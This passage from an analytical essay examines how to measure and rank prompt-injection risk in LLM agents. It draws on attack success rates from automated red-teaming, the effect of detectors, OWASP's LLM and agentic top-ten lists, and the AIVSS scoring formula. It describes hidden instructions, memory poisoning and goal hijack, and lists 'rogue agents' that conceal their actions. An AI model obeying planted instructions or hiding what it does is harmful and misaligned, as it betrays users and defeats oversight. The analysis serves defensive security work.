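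In a test that Anthropic published in July 2026, every successful prompt injection occurred in one of 14 scenarios. Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its graphical interface, and Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts in each scenario. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. If all the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. The success rate was about 7.5% in one scenario and zero in the other 13, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the rate in any of them.

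Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula predicts. For several models in the follow-up competition, successes came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it.

Detection has the opposite effect. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make it more likely that somebody will notice. If each failed attempt has a chance *d* of getting the attacker blocked for good, the chance of ever succeeding is

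*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* at 1% and *d* at 10%, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 9%, no matter how many attempts were planned. Good monitoring can therefore protect an application that would fail any long test.

But an attacker doesn't have to keep attacking one target. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. At 1% per inbox, the attacker can expect about ten victims, and each company sees only one attempt. These attempts are not independent, because an email that fools one agent will probably fool others built on the same model. This makes both a very large number of victims and none at all more likely than the formula implies.

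### When nearly every application fails

For the same system card, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each of them. Anthropic also measured the effect of its detectors, which check the material an agent reads for planted instructions. (All four models reasoned step by step before answering.)

| Model | Successful attempts, no detectors | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with detectors | Scenarios with a success |
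| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The share of successful attempts ranges from 13% to 91%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success ranges only from 35 to 40. On Opus 5, the detectors reduce an attacker's chance of success on a single attempt from 91% to 18%. Counting only the scenarios with a success would show no benefit from the detectors, because the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

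Anthropic regards this test as far more favourable to the attacker than real conditions. But if OWASP used a similar test and counted any application that failed at least once, prompt injection would top a list ordered by incidence. It would stay there even if defences improved greatly, because an application that failed on 18% of attempts would count the same as one that failed on 91%. By contrast, the web incidence rates average a few per cent for each CWE, so they have room to rise or fall.

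Anthropic attacked Fable 5.1 ten times in each of 110 web browser scenarios, with its detectors and a second safeguard that blocks dangerous actions turned on, and no attack succeeded. The Decoder contrasted a similar result for Opus 5 with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Such results are compatible with that admission because, even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,100 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.27%. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would have a 93% chance of producing at least one success. Anthropic had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they weren't tailored to Fable 5.1.

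If prompt injection eventually succeeds against most applications, the difference in risk between them depends mainly on what each model can access and do. Suppose attackers have a 95% chance of eventually succeeding against one application and a 99% chance against another. That difference hardly matters if the first can only read public help pages and the second can read the payroll and send email.

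The leads of the LLM list already advise limiting that reach. According to Poireault, OWASP's Ariel Fogel, who works for the security vendor Pillar Security, cited a rule of thumb from Meta that an agent working without human approval should have no more than two of the three features in Willison's "lethal trifecta". But Fogel warned that researchers have shown attacks that need only two of them.

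A model's access is also easier to test. If the surrounding software blocks all email to outside addresses, the block works on every run, regardless of the model's output. A tester can check for the block once and record a yes or no, and the share of applications without one is a meaningful incidence rate. Excessive agency and improper output handling may therefore suit web-style testing better than prompt injection does.

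Recording excessive agency still requires somebody to judge whether an assistant needs to send email to outsiders. A formal restriction also may not stop an attack. According to Fogel, lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

Anthropic published prompt injection results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and again on September 1:

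| Test of Claude Opus 5 | July | September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding (original Shade), successful attempts | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Coding (original Shade), scenarios with a success | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

Part of the change came from the tests. Gray Swan's benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The September tests also included a feature of Anthropic's products that the July tests had left out, in which an older model, Opus 4.8, answers in place of the newer one when a filter detects a sensitive topic such as hacking. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5. Opus 4.8 had failed on 7.03% of attempts in July, so the higher September rate is probably weak evidence about Opus 5 itself. But the combined rate is the relevant one for developers whose applications call Opus 5.

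A default setting caused another error. Anthropic explains that its newer models reason before answering unless the developer turns reasoning off, and Gray Swan had left it on in its earlier tests "without thinking". With reasoning off, the attack success rate against Opus 5 in the graphical interface test was 3.57%, not 0.39%. A developer could make the same mistake in a live application and never learn that a test result no longer applied.

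Updates can also make an earlier result too pessimistic. Dziemian and colleagues ran the same attacks against two generations of Google's model, and 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against Gemini 3 Pro.

Connecting a new tool can change how often prompt injection succeeds, even if the model stays the same. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. A company that had tested the model as a coding assistant and later let it control a screen would have needed to test it again.

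The benchmarks also go out of date. Attacks from the 2025 competition made most models fail within ten tries that year, so the benchmark hardly separated them. By July 2026 Anthropic had stopped using it because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, which made them hard to tell apart.

Many LLM applications also share a few underlying models, so one provider's update can change the results for thousands of applications on the same day. Web applications share components too, but many of their flaws come from code that separate teams wrote. Testing 1,000 LLM applications built on one model would therefore reveal less than the sample size suggests, and the results could be out of date long before OWASP's next edition.

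### What testing can still do

A fixed number of attempts solves part of the problem. Gray Swan's benchmark subjects every model to attacks from the same collection and gives the chance of a success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Anthropic published these results in September:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
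| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%, so the test does distinguish between models at 15 attempts. OWASP could similarly define an incidence rate as the share of applications that fail at least once in 15 standard attempts. The number 15 would be arbitrary, but everyone would use it.

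Standard scenarios make results comparable only if the scenarios resemble what the application does. Success rates in *INFUSE* varied substantially between tasks, and an assistant that can't send email will always pass a test whose attack depends on sending it. Testers also need to check that the application still does its job, because one that refused every request would pass a test that measured only attacks. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4% of runs, but its task completion rate fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

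A tester needs about 2,300 independent attempts on each application to have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 1% from one of 2%. Testing 1,000 applications would take about 2.3 million attempts, more than were made in the 2025 competition. Automated attackers such as Shade make that many attempts feasible. Because successes cluster, adding scenarios is usually better than making more attempts at the same ones.

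Testers can deal with ageing attacks by updating them often and rerunning an older model each time, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, so that they don't mistake a harder test for a weaker model. Gray Swan has held its follow-up competition six times since late 2025, according to the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

All these results come from models in scenarios that testers built, whereas OWASP's web data come from applications that organisations use. Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty that is closer to real use, because participants attack production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Penetration testers are probably the most promising source of data on the assistants that companies build for their own staff. They could report to OWASP how many LLM applications they tested and how many failed, as contributors to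 the web list do, along with the model version, connected tools and number of attempts.

Those who publish such figures often have a commercial interest in them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of simulated office work, advertises its leading attack success rates against models from every major provider, and alarming rates help the security vendor sell protection. Anthropic sells the models that come out best in its own comparisons, and Gray Swan works with the developers whose models it tests. A penetration-testing firm looks more useful to a client when it finds something. If it could choose how many attempts to make, it could find a failure in almost any application, so OWASP would have to set the number of attempts before asking for data.

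## Scoring severity instead: the OWASP AI scoring system and the list for agents

An attack's success rate doesn't show how much damage the attack would do. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates the severity of one flaw in one system, so an assessor needs no count of incidents or tested applications. Huang (2026), the project's lead, announced version 0.8 on March 19 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP's separate top ten for AI agents, published in December 2025, also rests on expert opinion and examples instead of counts.

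### One flaw, two scores

An AIVSS assessor starts with the flaw's base score under CVSS v4.0. The assessor then rates ten features of the system as absent (0), partial (0.5) or full (1), adds up the ratings, and calculates:

uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of ratings / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP recommends defaults of 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1 for the mitigation factor.

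Two applications built on the same model might both read the supplier's brochure containing a hidden instruction. One is a chatbot that can only answer questions in plain text. The other is an agent that sends email and changes files without approval, acts with the permissions of whichever employee it is helping, and remembers earlier tasks.

| Factor | What earns a 1 | Chatbot | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
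| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 | 1 |
| Language | Ordinary-language prompts directly drive its actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak safeguards | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
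| Persistence | Memory lasts from one session to the next | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | Can freely take on other roles or permissions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Coordinates with many other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 2 | 6 |

In the chatbot, the hidden instruction can only distort an answer, which gives a base score of 5.3. In the agent, it can leak, alter or delete files, which gives 8.7. With the default multipliers, the scores are:

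chatbot: 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 6.2 (medium)

agent: 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 9.5 (critical)

Most of the difference comes from the base score. Even with the chatbot's ratings, the agent would have scored 9.0. The power to send email and change files counts twice because it raises both the base score and the rating for tools. OWASP builds in this overlap by telling assessors that the base score should include damage to every system the agent can reach.

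### How the formula squeezes the scores

The uplift closes a fixed share of the gap between the base score and 10. If the ratings add up to 7.5, that share is about 73%, so even a flaw with a base score near zero ends up at about 7.3, which is high. The ratings add up to at least 7.5 in seven of OWASP's ten worked examples. Base scores across all ten range from 2.1 to 9.4, yet seven of the final scores are critical and three are high.

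OWASP advises users to treat scores in the same severity band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent. This is sensible because the scores show only an order and the decimals mean little. But under this advice, the ten risks in the examples fall into only two groups, with seven tied at the top.

The mitigation factor multiplies the score of a flaw behind strong defences by 0.67, so a flaw that would otherwise score the maximum of 10 scores 6.7, or medium. A defence that stops 99.9% of attacks lowers the score by the same third as one that barely qualifies as strong. OWASP chose 0.67 by consensus and calls it provisional until organisations report how well their defences work.

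### Judgement, and whether raters agree

Only the threat multiplier is close to a matter of fact. One of OWASP's examples shows how much the other inputs depend on the assessor. In it, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. OWASP gives the assistant a 1 for self-modification because it "updates its own goal state". Under the scoring rules, however, a system must be able to change tools or control flow, or run code, to get a 1, and one that can update only its own prompts and settings gets 0.5. With 0.5, the final score drops from 7.1 to 6.7, and the severity from high to medium.

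The base score also depends on judgement, as the two published scores for EchoLeak showed. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one cause of such differences. One vulnerability may allow both a difficult attack and an easy one, with different consequences. Some assessors score the attack with the greatest impact, while others mix features of both.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026), a study of Google's protocol for letting AI agents make payments, provides the best evidence on agreement between raters. Eight raters from universities and industry each assessed 15 of 25 threats. They filled in the CVSS metrics and the ten ratings, and the researchers calculated the scores. When two raters assessed the same threat, their scores fell in the same severity band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for agreement by chance, was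 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98.

That is encouraging, but the raters had detailed rules, two practice examples and a fixed description of each system. Teams that have to work out for themselves what their agent can do would probably agree less. Even when raters agree on every input, an update to AIVSS can change the score substantially. The study used version 0.5, which averages the base score and the sum of the ratings. Aviv and colleagues gave an attack that reuses a payment authorisation a base score of 8.9 and ratings that added up to 4, which produced a score of 6.3, or medium. The same numbers give 9.3, or critical, in version 0.8, although the sum might change slightly because the new version replaced one of the ten factors.

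Scorers can also agree and still be wrong. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested a different severity scale, which grades what an agent actually did, by having three AI models apply it. The models agreed closely (alpha of 0.91), but all three scored the attacks that escalated step by step as 4 instead of the correct 6.

AIVSS seems too new to have attracted much published criticism, but research on older scoring systems also suggests that it may conflict with other systems. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four systems, including CVSS, and found little or no agreement about the same vulnerabilities, probably because each measures something different. One of the four, SSVC, uses a decision tree to choose a response. OWASP is adapting SSVC for agents and intends it to be used alongside AIVSS, so a team may have to decide which to follow when the two conflict.

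### The top ten for agents

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications has the numbering of a ranking. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the leaders' account of the list, give a real example for six of the ten entries:

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
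| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent exceed its role | – |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent loads a poisoned component while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Ordinary-language input leads to running an attacker's code | AutoGPT |
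| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted memories change later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | – |
| 8. Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps | – |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve harm | – |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent conceals what it does or acts on its own | Replit |

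The leaders describe these risks as the "lived experience" of the first organisations to adopt agents. One example proves that something can happen, but not how often. EchoLeak, the example for the top entry, had no known victim.

According to OWASP (2025), the list followed more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report hundreds of contributors, thousands of comments, and a review board that included people from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. Neither account mentions a vote, a count or a scoring formula, or explains why goal hijack comes first. SecurityInfoWatch's *OWASP Releases First Top 10 List Targeting Security Risks* (2025) nevertheless describes the list as "a ranking of key risks".

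The accounts also differ on where the entries came from. The leaders say they designed the entries to respond to incidents. The AIVSS team says the list is largely based on the ten core risks in its own scoring document, and matches each entry to one or more of them. OWASP has now put those core risks in several orders, and the orders conflict:

| Core risk | Place in the AIVSS document | Example score | Contributors' survey | Main match in the agent list |
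| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool misuse | 1 | 9.9 | Upper middle | 2 and 5 |
| Access control violation | 2 | 9.7 | First | 3 and 10 |
| Cascading failures | 3 | 9.4 | Near the bottom | 8 |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | 7 | 9.2 | Just behind first | None |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 10 | 7.1 | Just behind first | 1 |

OWASP says the AIVSS document lists risks from the highest expert-assessed severity to the lowest. Goal manipulation is last and has the lowest example score. Yet it came near the top of a December 2025 survey of contributors, and it corresponds to the first entry on the list for agents.

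The average scores of the ten risks in the survey differed by at most 31% of the scale. OWASP takes this to mean that the risks are closely connected. It could also mean that the contributors disagreed and their answers averaged out near the middle. Either way, the survey only weakly supports any exact order.

OWASP's LLM list covers any application that uses a language model, while its agent list covers systems that plan and act over several steps. Sotiropoulos and colleagues explain that the LLM project had already covered excessive agency but they wanted to go deeper. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a guide by the security vendor Aikido, adds that agents choose tools and other agents while running, and reuse memory across sessions and users. It also describes the list's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks.

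The two lists overlap. EchoLeak illustrates goal hijack on the agent list and fits prompt injection on the LLM list, and both lists have a supply chain entry. Excessive agency has also risen to third on the LLM list since the agent list came out, so the LLM list still covers that subject. Somebody building an agent needs both lists, and the numbering doesn't show whether the second entry on one matters more than the third on the other.

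### What severity leaves out

Scoring severity has a clear advantage for a new technology because a team can score a planned agent before anyone has attacked it, while a ranking by incidents requires data on past incidents. The score also depends on the particular system, as the brochure example shows, whereas prompt injection has the same published rank for the chatbot and the agent.

But AIVSS has no term for how often a flaw occurs or how often attackers try to exploit it. One OWASP example, an agent that shuts down a city's water supply after malware feeds it false data, scores 9.2, while the assistant that gives inaccurate answers scores 7.1. Suppose the shutdown happens to one such agent in 10,000 each year and costs $5 million, while the inaccurate answers affect one assistant in ten each year and cost $20,000. The expected annual losses are $500 per water agent and $2,000 per assistant.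 A shutdown could also endanger lives, which may justify ranking it first, but people should make that choice deliberately, after considering frequency.

Severity scores also can't rank categories for the whole field, because each category contains both mild and severe cases. Goal manipulation scored 7.1 because OWASP chose an assistant that could do little harm. Aviv and colleagues scored an attack in which planted text makes a shopping agent seek broader payment authority than its user intended. With their base score of 8.3 and ratings totaling 6.5, version 0.8 gives 9.4. Both cases involve manipulating an agent's goals, so the category's rank depends on which case someone scores. To get a typical score for the category, OWASP would need to know how prevalent each kind of case is.

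MITRE's method of multiplying frequency by severity would account for both, but it needs frequency counts that hardly exist for LLM applications. A single team has an easier task because it needs estimates for only one application.

### Local scores for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. The team uses OWASP's LLM categories as an unranked checklist and asks how each could cause harm. The table lists three of them alphabetically. All the figures are invented, and the AIVSS scores assume base scores of 5.3, 7.1 and 6.9 and ratings that add up to 5.

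| Risk | What happens in this shop | AIVSS | Events a year | Loss per event | Expected annual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | A customer's message tricks the agent into an undeserved refund | 7.6 | 200 | $60 | $12,000 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The agent reveals another customer's order and address | 8.5 | 2 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Unbounded consumption | A bot floods the agent with long requests | 8.4 | 4 | $1,500 | $6,000 |

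All three AIVSS scores are high, so they are tied under OWASP's advice. Ranking the risks by expected loss puts disclosure first, although the published LLM list puts prompt injection first.

Estimating losses in money also avoids an oddity of severity bands. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated attacks on LLM systems with OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology. It rated one attack medium and another high, even though the first had the higher product of likelihood and impact (33.1 versus 32.1). This happened because the method sets the band from likelihood and impact separately, and the first attack's impact of 5.8 was just below the threshold for high.

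The team can then compare remedies. A check in ordinary code that limits the agent to the logged-in customer's orders saves $27,000 a year if it costs $5,000 a year and prevents 90% of disclosures. Paying someone $20,000 a year to approve every refund would save at most $12,000, so it isn't worth doing yet. If the shop lets the agent issue larger refunds and the average loss rises to $300, prompt injection costs $60,000 a year and moves to first place. For a chatbot that only gives product advice and can't access orders or refunds, unbounded consumption might be the only one of the three risks worth spending money on. OWASP likewise tells AIVSS users to reassess a system whenever they add a tool, a model or a new source of memory.

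The event rates are the least reliable figures. If disclosures happen once every two years instead of twice a year, their expected loss drops to $7,500, and prompt injection ranks first. A shop with a new agent has no history to show which estimate is right. It would have to use a rate from similar shops, so even a purely local ranking would benefit from public data on how often these failures happen.
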